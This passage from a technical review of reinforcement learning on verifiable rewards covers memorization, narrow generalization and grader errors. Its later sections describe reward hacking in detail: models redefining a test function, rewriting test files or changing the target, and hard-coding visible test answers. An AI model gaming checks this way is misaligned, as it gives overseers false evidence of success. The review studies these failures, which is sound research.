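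This may also explain how one score at the end of a rollout of perhaps hundreds of thousands of tokens can teach a model much, a question raised in the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). A few bits are enough if they select a way of working that the model already has. Some of the 15-point gain may reflect answer format, though, since the same paper also includes a baseline from earlier work in which the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K.

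Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, turned the size of an update into a guarantee. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters by RLVR, trained a student copy to imitate it using a very small update, and rounded the numbers in that update to five levels. The student kept 84% to 97% of the first model's accuracy. If the compressed update takes $C$ bits, and the student makes $n$ attempts at each of $m$ training problems, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its accuracy on fresh problems from the same source falls short of its training accuracy by no more than

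$$\left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

For an update of 5,000 bits, 64 attempts per problem and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit on the shortfall is about 7 points with 456,285 training problems, the size of their mathematics set. With 7,500 problems, the limit for the same update is 54 points, which guarantees almost nothing. The number of bits per problem matters because an update with far fewer bits than problems cannot store a separate answer for each one.

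In all four domains that Zhu and colleagues tested, the guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. But the guarantee applies only to the compressed student. When they gave the same model a standard LoRA update, a common type of small add-on to a model's weights, the formula gave no guarantee. The formula also relies on the grader's scores being correct, so a grader exploit that works on fresh problems would be counted as accuracy.

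### Twenty passes through MATH

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the roughly 7,500 training problems of MATH for 20 epochs (full passes through the problems), with eight rollouts per problem in each epoch. They validated it on MATH-500, which comes from the same collection. The training success rate and the validation score rose together during the first five epochs. After that, the training success rate rose from 68.69% to 77.06%, while the validation score stayed near 72%.

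The training rate was about 3 points below the validation score at epoch 5 and about 5 points above it at the end, so the final gap understates the change of 8 points. Differences in decoding could explain the level of either curve, but they are unlikely to explain why one of them climbed for 15 epochs. If the later gain in the training rate had carried over fully to the validation problems, validation accuracy would have reached about 80%. The standard error of a score on 500 problems is about 2 points, so chance is also an unlikely explanation. The model memorized by the definition used here, though the curves cannot show whether it learned final answers or ways of solving those particular problems.

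The distribution of updates across problems fits this reading. Problems that the model solved in seven or eight of its eight rollouts made up 16.0% of the training weight at the start and 64.3% by the end. Under GRPO, a problem with eight successes has no effect on the model's weights. This run's scores match those of a simpler method in the same paper, which gives each correct rollout +1 and each wrong one −1 without subtracting the group's average. That rule keeps reinforcing solutions to problems the model has already mastered.

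The later epochs had another cost, which pass@1 does not register. On two harder benchmarks, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, the average pass@1 moved from 37.3% at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. A problem with success probability $p$ contributes

$$1-(1-p)^{256}$$

to pass@256. If $p$ drops from 1% to 0.1%, pass@1 on that problem loses less than one point, but pass@256 drops from 92% to 23%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to sampling. The model reinforces the correct solutions it samples most often, so probability moves away from rare ones. What this implies for the range of problems a model can solve is a matter of dispute. For the gap, it means that a flat pass@1 curve can hide a change in how the model behaves on unfamiliar problems. It is not evidence of memorization in itself, since a model could lose variety without storing anything about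 particular problems.

Chen and colleagues also tested early stopping with a training method that gives less weight to positive rewards. Stopping after 5 epochs instead of 20 raised pass@256 by 1.5 to 3.7 points on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, but lowered pass@1 by 2.2 to 2.9 points. Because the later epochs still improved pass@1 with this method, the plateau in the first run does not mean that training generally stops improving held-out accuracy after the fifth epoch.

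### Training on a single example

When Wang and colleagues trained on a single problem, benchmark scores kept rising long after training accuracy had levelled off, which they call post-saturation generalization. In one run, they filled each batch with 128 copies of the wind-pressure problem and sampled eight rollouts for each copy, or 1,024 per step. Training accuracy reached its ceiling before step 100, but the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem as the only example, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

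After about 1,400 steps and more than 1.4 million rollouts on the wind-pressure problem, the model's outputs on it began to mix the correct calculation with long stretches of unintelligible text in several languages. This text did not lower the reward, which depended on the final answer. The model still wrote readable solutions to test problems, and at step 1,860 it scored 74% on MATH-500.

Two features of the set-up help explain how learning could continue. The model still fails occasionally at near-perfect training accuracy, and when one rollout in a group of eight fails, it gets an advantage of −2.65. The entropy bonus also continues to affect the updates when all rewards are equal. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the model improved little after step 150.

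The wind-pressure problem doesn't account for the whole rise from 36% to 74%. In the runs without any reward, the entropy bonus alone produced most of the gain within 20 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the improvement from some examples to answer format, along with a good part of the gain from training on many problems. The effect also depends on the model. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training on the wind-pressure problem raised the MATH-500 score only from 40.8% to 45.8%.

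Even so, the single-example runs show that training accuracy can saturate without harming test accuracy. A run on 1,209 problems in the same study shows that test accuracy can also fall before training accuracy saturates. After 2,000 steps, its training accuracy had still not levelled off, but its test scores had made no significant progress since step 1,000 and had begun to drop. A developer who watched only the training curves would have misjudged which run had a problem.

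### Repeating a fixed amount of data

Both of those studies let the number of training steps grow along with the number of repetitions. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, separated the two. They fixed the total number of problem presentations and varied how many distinct problems supplied them:

$$D_{\text{unique}} \times \tau = D_{\text{total}}$$

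A run with a reuse factor $\tau$ of 25 therefore made 25 passes through a subset 1/25 the size of the total. The subsets had the same mix of difficulty, and every pass went from easy problems to hard ones. Tan and colleagues ran the experiment on base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, repeated each configuration three times, and measured the error rate on 500 held-out problems from the same source.

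Repeating problems up to 25 times produced no significant loss compared with using more distinct problems, but there was clear overfitting at 100 repetitions. The paper concludes that moderate reuse is a good strategy when problems are scarce, and that the number of optimization steps matters more than the number of distinct problems. With 500 test problems and three runs, the experiment could have missed a loss of a point or two at 25 repetitions. It also can't separate the effects of repetition and variety, because the run with 100 repetitions also had the fewest distinct problems.

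The 20 passes of the MATH run fall within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless, and the two results agree, since held-out accuracy in the MATH run stopped rising but did not fall. The training score kept rising, so a gap of several points can open with no loss of pass@1 on new problems. The Dafny run described earlier made about 13 passes through its 618 tasks, which is enough repetition for memorization to contribute to its gap but too little to expect memorization alone to cause the late dip in validation reward.

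The single-example runs are harder to explain. By step 1,400 the model had trained on the same problem about 179,000 times, yet it scored as well on MATH-500 as a model trained on 1,209 problems. If repetition alone did the damage, 179,000 passes would be at least as harmful as 100. One possible explanation is that a single easy problem soon stops producing much of a learning signal. With a few hundred problems of mixed difficulty, the model would still solve many of them on some attempts and fail on others after dozens of passes, and each would keep pushing the model toward its own solution. The entropy bonus may also have protected the single-example runs. The two studies differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

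All three experiments also rely mainly on Qwen2.5 models, whose developers included pretraining data that improves their mathematics. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model for its runs on MATH for that reason. A model may have been trained on some of the problems before RLVR began, which separate tests can sometimes detect. Such a model may need only a few rewards to start producing an answer it has already learned. The number of repetitions that does harm could therefore be quite different for another model or subject.

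### False statements in rewarded rollouts

Training on mathematics rewards a model for its final answer, and much of what the model might memorize there is correct. Factual questions show more clearly that this kind of reward can also reinforce false statements in the reasoning. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models with GRPO for one epoch on 3,609 questions and looked for false statements in the reasoning of rollouts that ended in a correct answer. For example, a model might claim that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correctly name it as the highest mountain, and the update would raise the probability of both statements.

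Checkpoints saved before and after the update answered a multiple-choice question for each false statement, which offered the statement and three other options. The models chose their own false statement 4.83 percentage points more often after it had appeared in a rewarded rollout. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements they made on questions outside the training set. The effect persisted after a second epoch, and a penalty on drift from the starting model reduced it by only about half a point. It was equally strong for false statements that the model took back later in the same rollout.

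The rise was largest on hard questions, probably because of the advantage formula. In a group of eight rollouts, a single correct one has an advantage of +2.65, whereas each correct one has an advantage of +0.38 when seven succeed. Any error in the single correct rollout is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly. Correct answers to hard questions are also the most likely to come from luck or faulty reasoning.

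This is memory of training rollouts, not the kind of problem memorization that could explain the gap. The false statement did not earn the reward, and repeating it would not raise the training score. A model could learn many such statements while its scores on training and held-out questions rose together. In these experiments, accuracy on test questions improved over two epochs by 3.22% on average for general trivia and 8.93% for questions about a set of articles and stories.

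The information argument limits only what the model can learn about the answer key from a reward of at most one bit. The model can still reinforce any amount of its own text, because the update acts on every token of the rollout. Morris and colleagues expect accidental details to cancel out over many samples, but here some remained after a single pass. The control used questions that the models never trained on, so it can't separate the effect of the reward from that of training on the question at all. Comparing false statements from accepted and rejected rollouts on the same question would separate the two. The multiple-choice test measures recognition, but the models also became more likely to write the false statements in response to the original question.

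## Learning a skill that works only on similar problems

A model with a narrow fit can solve new problems from the same source as its training problems, but it fails when the kind, difficulty or format of the problems changes. A model that has only memorized its training problems fails even on new problems from the same source.

### A test with three scores

Testing for both requires scores on the training problems, fresh problems of the same kind, and shifted problems. The table gives invented scores for one model before training and after each of three different training runs.

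| | Training problems | Fresh problems, same kind | Shifted problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| After run A | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| After run B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| After run C | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

Run A mostly produced memorization, since 0.35 of its 0.40 gain disappears on fresh problems. Run B produced a narrow fit, and run C produced a skill that also carries over to the shifted problems. B and C get the same score on an ordinary validation set, which is drawn from the same source as the training problems.

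As with the four-cell table, the comparison has to use gains over the untrained model, but even gains can mislead if the held-out problems differ in difficulty from the training problems. Suppose training raises a model's chance of getting any single step right from 0.8 to 0.9, whatever the problem. Its success rate rises from 0.41 to 0.66 on four-step problems, but only from 0.01 to 0.12 on 20-step problems. The gain on the 20-step problems is less than half as large, even though the skill has carried over completely.

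The scores should also all come from the same grader, preferably the reference grader. If they come from the training grader, an exploit that works only on problems like those in training produces the same pattern of scores as run B.

Before RLVR existed, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) drew a similar distinction in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, between generalization within a task and generalization to a changed task. Their agents learned in simulators where a random seed sets the starting state. The agents trained on some seeds and were tested on 100 others. On Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, about ten training seeds were enough for good performance on new ones. On a throwing task with five possible targets, the agent still overfitted with 100 training seeds. Testing on new seeds can reveal memorization of particular starting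 states, but testing for a skill that works only on similar problems requires changing the simulator.

### Training on the test set itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how much a model gains from training on the test problems themselves. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training split and another on its test split, using GRPO for five epochs, and scored both on the test split. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two copies' scores, averaged over ten evaluation runs, were nearly identical.

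| Benchmark | Untrained | Trained on training split | Trained on test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80% | 74.04% | 74.00% |
| GSM8K | 88.40% | 91.72% | 91.87% |
| DeepScaler | 35.70% | 42.36% | 42.64% |

Supervised training on MATH gave a very different result. A copy of the model trained on worked solutions to the training problems scored 42.0%, while a copy trained on the test split scored 64.2%.

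In the three-score test, the score on training problems comes from the model trained on the test split, and the score on fresh problems comes from the other model. The two scores are nearly equal, which is good evidence that five epochs of GRPO caused little memorization. This result also agrees with the run of 20 passes through MATH described earlier, where training success exceeded validation success only after the fifth epoch.

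Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks are no longer a sufficient measure of generalization, because having seen the test problems gives a model no advantage. But successful generalization to new problems of the same kind would also produce equal scores. The result doesn't show how the models do on other kinds of problems, which Chen and colleagues examined in three further experiments.

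In the most direct experiment, researchers represented 44,785 problems as numerical vectors of their meaning, trained models on 2,000 that lay close together, and tested them on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distance from the training set. The 7B model gained 7.25 points over its untrained version on the nearest set, then 6.5, 5.0 and 1.25, and lost 2.5 points on the farthest. The 3B model gained 2.25 points on the nearest set and lost 3.75 on the farthest. With 80 problems per set, a loss of 2.5 points amounts to two problems, so the evidence that training did harm is weak. The steady decline with distance is more convincing, although both models were tested on the same problems, so their results aren't independent.

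Chen and colleagues used a language model to sort MATH problems into five difficulty levels, then trained a separate model on each level. They report that models trained on easy problems do poorly on hard ones. The 3B model trained on the easiest level scored 97.5% on new problems from that level and 32.5% on problems from the hardest. But before training, the 3B model had scored only 22.5% on the hardest problems, so training on easy problems seems to have improved its accuracy on hard ones.

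Their 7B copy trained on the hardest level seems to have memorized its training problems rather than learned a skill that works only on similar ones. Its score rose from 52% to 64% on those training problems, but only from 50% to 52.5% on fresh problems of the same level. This reading is tentative because the fresh scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies only 40 problems per level.

The last experiment used problems that changed the rules of mathematics. One required adding and subtracting before multiplying and dividing, but the model used the normal order. The trained 7B model answered 74.8% of ordinary problems correctly and 41.2% of altered ones. Chen and colleagues give no score for the untrained model on the altered problems, so the weakness may have existed before reinforcement learning.

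### Changing the problems deliberately

Generated problems give an experimenter more control over how test problems differ from training problems. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) built 40 generators of mathematics problems and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems per experiment. They tested it on new problems of the kind used in training and on problems that were more complex, combined two skills the model had practised separately, or required a different method.

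Transfer to more complex problems varied by subject. Training on the two lowest levels of complexity raised accuracy on logic-grid puzzles by 61 points on new problems at those levels and by 53 points on harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Transfer was weaker when problems combined two skills. The model learned most of the separate skills well, but usually improved little or not at all on problems that required both. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve its performance on problems that combined them.

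After training, accuracy was mostly near zero on problems that needed a new method. The model may have learned a skill that works only on similar problems, but these problems could equally have been beyond its capacity, since it rarely solved them before training either. The matrix rank results help more in distinguishing these explanations. Before training, the model solved 70% of the matrix problems designed to need an unfamiliar method. Training raised its accuracy on ordinary matrix problems by 56 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar ones by 30 points. A capacity limit can't explain why the model lost an ability it already had.

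A follow-up on programming, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), gave a more favourable result for combined skills. Models learned to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. They practised on rotating containers and rotating objects separately, and were then tested on problems where both rotated. The models combined the two skills, which also carried over to smaller containers with more frequent collisions. They still struggled with starting conditions that produce perfectly periodic motion, which require a different approach.

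In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) also recorded how the model reached its answers. For each problem, the model received the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and had to find several different inputs that produce a given output. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18 functions and tested it on others. The grader ran the function on every proposed input and removed duplicates, so a wrong answer was very unlikely to earn credit.

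On six unseen functions of the same kind as those in training, the model scored about 91%. It stayed above 80% when problems asked for three to six inputs instead of two. On functions whose output is longer or shorter than their input, it scored 6%. The model worked backwards from the output in 85% of its attempts on the familiar kind of function, but in only 48% on the length-changing functions. In the other attempts on those functions, it guessed whole strings and checked them, often until it ran out of tokens.

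Mixing in problems with exactly one correct input partly fixed this failure. Over three runs, average accuracy on the length-changing functions rose from 5.3% to 21.7%, and the share of attempts in which the model worked backwards rose from 48% to 93%. Adding more functions of the original type did not help, so variety alone does not explain the improvement. The same starting model did better after different training, so the original failure was not purely a capacity limit.

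Pang and Wang treat the choice of strategy as the main cause. In their main run, accuracy on these functions was 6.0% with the original training and 25.2% with the mixture. If the mixture had changed only how often the model worked backwards, accuracy could have reached at most about 11%. Most of the gain must have come from the model carrying out its chosen approach better or using it on more suitable problems.

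### Agents in new environments

An agent acts over many turns, so a new environment can change the available actions and the feedback as well as the task. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in five environments: online shopping (WebShop), question answering with search (SearchQA), crafting items in a game (TextCraft), household tasks (AlfWorld) and a grid world (BabyAI). They averaged each agent's score over eight attempts per task.

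Skills carried over well between difficulty levels within an environment. Training the 7B model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Skills carried over much less well to other environments.

| 7B model trained in | Gain in the same environment | Average gain in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 |
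| AlfWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 |

Averaged over the five agents, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment where each agent was trained and 3.4 points in other environments. The 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3 points, respectively. A held-out set of new tasks from the training environment would have measured only the larger gain.

The worst transfer was from BabyAI, the grid world, to shopping, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.59 to 10.25. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI listing the available actions at every turn, which the agent came to rely on. But the 3B model had the same lists during training, and its shopping score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Reliance on the lists may be part of the cause, but it doesn't explain why one model's score fell while the other's rose.

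Transfer can also depend on direction. Training on search raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18.5 points, while training on shopping raised its search score by only 2.1. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry between subjects. They trained three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one each on mathematics, programming, and questions that draw on knowledge of fields such as law and medicine. Training on mathematics or programming helped with the other but not with the knowledge questions, whereas training on the knowledge questions helped with both. Training on one set of problems can therefore help with another even when the reverse isn't true, so we can't tell in advance whether a skill will carry over just by measuring how similar the problems look.

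Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in others. The models differ in their training methods and data, so this comparison is less controlled than the three training runs.

### What a held-out set must contain

A developer can establish memorization by randomly splitting the training source into training and held-out problems and scoring both sets the same way. To establish that the model learned a skill that works only on similar problems, the developer also needs problems that differ from the training problems in a known way, and the untrained model's score on them.

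The more closely a held-out set resembles the training data, the better it isolates memorization, but the more easily it hides a narrow fit. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built an extreme case in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. Every question began with the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels. They first used supervised training to teach a small model two patterns of behaviour, answering A questions while refusing B questions, and the reverse. The model followed each pattern about half the time.

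They then applied reinforcement learning to A questions alone. Accuracy on held-out A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on the same questions with a B label fell from 0.40 to zero. A held-out set of only A questions would have shown only the improvement. Because the earlier supervised stage set up this failure, the experiment shows that it can happen but not how often it does.

A milder version appeared in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), where nothing was planted. Reinforcement learning on seven variants of an agent's tool interface raised scores by an average of 3.0 points on those variants and 0.3 points on variants not used in training.

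The held-out set must therefore differ from the training data in whatever ways the developer wants to claim the skill can handle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot learning, warns that randomly splitting recorded episodes can leave the same objects, scenes and instructions on both sides. *LeAct* (2026) avoids this in a card game by training on the ranks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 and testing on 3, 5, 7, 9 and jack. The stage of training that the split applies to also matters. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) labels 321 problem environments "unseen" because the supervised stage excluded them, but the later reinforcement learning included all of them. That split can test what the supervised stage contributed, but it can't show whether the reinforcement learning taught a skill that works only on similar problems.

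Large training mixtures often have no matching test split, so researchers may be tempted to judge a benchmark's similarity to the training data by how trained models score on it. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) counts a benchmark as in-distribution if each of three RL-trained models keeps more than 97% of the untrained model's score on it. The paper presents this as a descriptive grouping and adds an experiment with an explicit training range. The rule would be circular as a test of whether a learned skill works only on similar problems, because any benchmark on which training substantially lowered a model's score would count as out-of-distribution by definition.

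## Exploiting errors in the grader

A model can also raise its reward by producing wrong outputs that the grader accepts. These false positives become a grader exploit when training makes them more frequent. Like a real skill, an exploit can carry over to new problems.

### From a false positive to an exploit

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a model can find an exploit through repeated reward alone, without seeing the grader's code. GRPO treats a false positive like a correct output, so once the model samples one, it produces the exploit more often in later batches and earns more reward.

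Training reinforces a grader exploit most strongly on problems that the model can't solve without it. Suppose one rollout in a group of eight uses a trick that the grader accepts. If the other seven fail, the trick has an advantage of +2.65. If three of the other seven are correct, its advantage is only +1.00, and if all seven are correct, it is zero.

A model can learn an exploit that it almost never tries before training. In one environment built from medium and hard LeetCode programming problems, the grader checked each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). A model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function but not the loophole. Before training, Qwen3-4B tried this in 0.09% of its outputs, so only about one in 70 groups of 16 rollouts would contain an attempt. It still discovered the loophole within 80 to 100 steps.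 After 200 steps, about 79% of its outputs on evaluation problems passed only because they replaced the tests. Another 14% replaced the tests even though their solutions were correct. Those outputs are not false positives, so the part of the gap caused by grader errors understates how often the model used the exploit.

Other attempts to train models to exploit a grader have largely failed. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* covers about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit, each with its own faulty grader. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for them. In one run, the difference between the faulty and secure graders' scores grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of that difference came from honest programs whose bugs the faulty grader's limited tests missed. The LeetCode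 environment may have produced a different result because its single loophole worked on every problem, whereas each of EleutherAI's exploits worked only with its own grader and so earned reward less often.

The type of error also matters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) distinguish random errors, which affect correct or wrong outputs with a fixed probability, from systematic ones, which depend on something in the problem or output. A random error rewards no particular behaviour, so the model can't learn to trigger it. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added different errors to an exact grader. Every step used new problems, so memorizing answers could not raise the reward.

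Moderate random errors slowed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. In other runs, the grader accepted any output that contained a chosen word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports final accuracies of 85.6% with the exact grader, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly sound arithmetic. With "python", it wrote a program it could not run, then made up the result.

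Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain a pattern $t$, and $A^*(y_i)$ the advantage that output $y_i$ would have under the exact grader. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means that outputs with the pattern are correct more often than average. In the experiments with three-word patterns, accuracy collapsed when a common pattern with a negative value was rewarded, while rewarding a common pattern with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with negative values tended to disappear, because correct outputs without them earned reward more often.

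The LeetCode loophole was much rarer than any of those patterns, but it still took over. The arithmetic models started with about 20% of their answers correct and could improve quickly, so they could easily earn reward by answering correctly. That is harder to do on difficult programming problems, which may be why the loophole survived there. Gupta and Joshi also report in their survey that exploits return most readily after early failures when honest reward is scarce.

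A grader's initial error rate is a poor guide to how much its errors will hurt final accuracy. Egashira and colleagues compared a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided grader accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse final accuracy, probably because it taught the model to overshoot or undershoot.

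### Inherited and amplified errors

A model usually produces some false positives, wrong outputs that the grader accepts, before reinforcement learning begins. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of the model's outputs before training and 90% afterwards, and 10% of the accepted outputs are wrong in both cases. False positives rise from 5% to 9% of all outputs, so the part of the gap caused by grader errors grows by 4 points. But training has not favoured wrong outputs over correct ones, because accepted outputs of both kinds have increased by the same factor.

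Training amplifies an error if the share of accepted outputs that are wrong also rises. In the first four-cell table, that share rose from 10% to 22% on training problems, and the grader part grew from 0.05 to 0.20. If the share had stayed at 10%, the grader part would have reached only 0.09, so amplification accounts for 0.11 of the 0.15 increase.

In theory, reinforcement learning can leave the mix exactly as it was. Li and colleagues start from a known result for training that maximizes reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy is

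$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs that earn the same reward on a problem $x$ have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change, even when one is a correct answer and the other is a false positive. Real training takes a finite number of steps, often with little or no penalty, and may not end at this policy.

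The share of accepted outputs that are wrong can also rise when averaged across problems, even if training amplifies errors on none of them. Suppose the grader accepts 90% of outputs on one problem, all correct, and 10% on another, where half of the accepted outputs are wrong. Across both problems, 5% of accepted outputs are wrong. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both without changing the wrong share on either, the pooled share rises to 25%. Amplification should therefore be measured separately for each problem.

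Amplification becomes more serious when it lowers true accuracy. For training that follows the exact gradient, this happens under the condition from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* given earlier, $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$, where $p$ is the share of outputs that the grader accepts and $q$ the wrong share of those. If $z = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$ is the log-odds that an accepted output is wrong, then $\dot q = q(1-q)\dot z$, and the condition simplifies to

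$$q\,\dot z > \frac{\dot p}{p}$$

The right side is the proportional growth rate of acceptance. For accuracy to fall, $z$ has to grow more than ten times as fast as this rate when a tenth of accepted outputs are wrong, but only more than twice as fast when half are wrong. The paper's simulations fit this pattern. With an initial wrong share of 0.5, correctness declined from the start. With 0.3 it rose and then fell, and with 0.1 it rose throughout the simulated period.

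The paper also derives what makes $z$ grow. For correct outputs $G$, false positives $H$ and rejected outputs $N$, let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the directions in which the model's weights would have to move to make each group more likely. Then

$$\dot z = p(1-p)\left[(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

The first term is positive if moving from rejected outputs toward correct ones also favours false positives over correct outputs. If rewarding correct outputs moves the model away from the exploit, the term is negative and can stop the exploit from growing. The second term is never negative and increases with $q$, so a more common exploit adds more to its own growth.

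In a language-model experiment from the paper, the task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a false positive. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% false positives and 40% rejected outputs. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. If the model had kept the original ratio of correct outputs to false positives, about half of the accepted outputs would have been correct. The planted examples and the hint made the exploit easy to learn, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often such a collapse happens by accident.

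### Countdown-Code

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied a case where the planting was accidental. The task is a version of the Countdown numbers game, in which a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. The model receives two Python files: solution.py, which contains the numbers, the target and an empty expression to fill in, and test.py, which contains a function that checks the answer. The model returns edited versions of both.

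The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test passes. The true reward, which never affects training, is 1 only if the expression solves the original problem. A model can therefore earn the proxy reward by rewriting the test so that it always passes, or by changing the numbers or the target in solution.py. An output counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

The experimenters first trained eight instruction-tuned models with GRPO on the proxy reward and a small formatting reward. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six got better at the actual game.

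Khalifa and colleagues then put those six through supervised fine-tuning before the same reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data came from OpenAI's o4-mini, a stronger model that sometimes rewrote the test when it could not find a solution. They followed the common practice of keeping every example that passed the test. This removed honest attempts that failed but kept the successful hacks, which made up about 1.2% of the 15,599 remaining examples.

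After fine-tuning, the six models still almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, and their true reward fell. The hacking rate stayed near zero for Llama-3.1-8B and below 20% for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. A more detailed analysis compared one fine-tuned model with one that had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone.

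| Model | Training | Hacking rate, greedy decoding | Hacking rate, temperature 1 | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 96.3% | 85.0% | Rewrote the test |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | GRPO only | 60.7% | 60.0% | Changed the target |

The larger model used the method in its fine-tuning data, while the smaller one found a different method. In one example, the smaller model failed to reach the target of 57, wrote that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, the value of its expression.

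Two controls support the conclusion that the contaminated examples caused the larger model to hack. It did not hack without fine-tuning, or when Khalifa and colleagues removed the dishonest examples first. With the clean data, its true reward reached about 0.78. The prompt probably made the exploit easier to find, though, because it asked for both files and said the model would get a reward only if the test passed.

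The concentration of dishonest examples also mattered. In a separate experiment with three smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them dishonest. Higher shares led to earlier hacking. Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80% with every mixture, including the one with only 100 dishonest examples. The original fine-tuning set had nearly twice that many dishonest examples but far more honest ones, and the model's rate had stayed below 20%. Training on fewer honest examples may also have contributed to the difference.

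### Hard-coded answers

The models trained on Countdown-Code also cheated on ordinary programming problems, but in a different way. Khalifa and colleagues tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, showing them up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest. One task was to write a function that sums squares. The visible tests expected 6 for the list [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9]. Qwen3-8B wrote a program that returned 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else.

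This practice, called hard-coding, differs from memorization, though the two can look alike because the output contains answers to particular cases. The model had learned to copy answers from the prompt, a strategy that works on any problem with visible tests, including problems it was not trained on. A memorized answer is stored in the model's weights and helps only with the problem it belongs to.

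Hard-coding therefore adds to the grader part of the gap, while memorizing correct answers adds to the problem part. A model could also do both, by learning the expected values of hidden tests from repeated rewards and writing them into its programs. Changing the visible values would help show where hard-coded values came from, since a model that copies would use the new values and one that relies on memory would keep the old ones.

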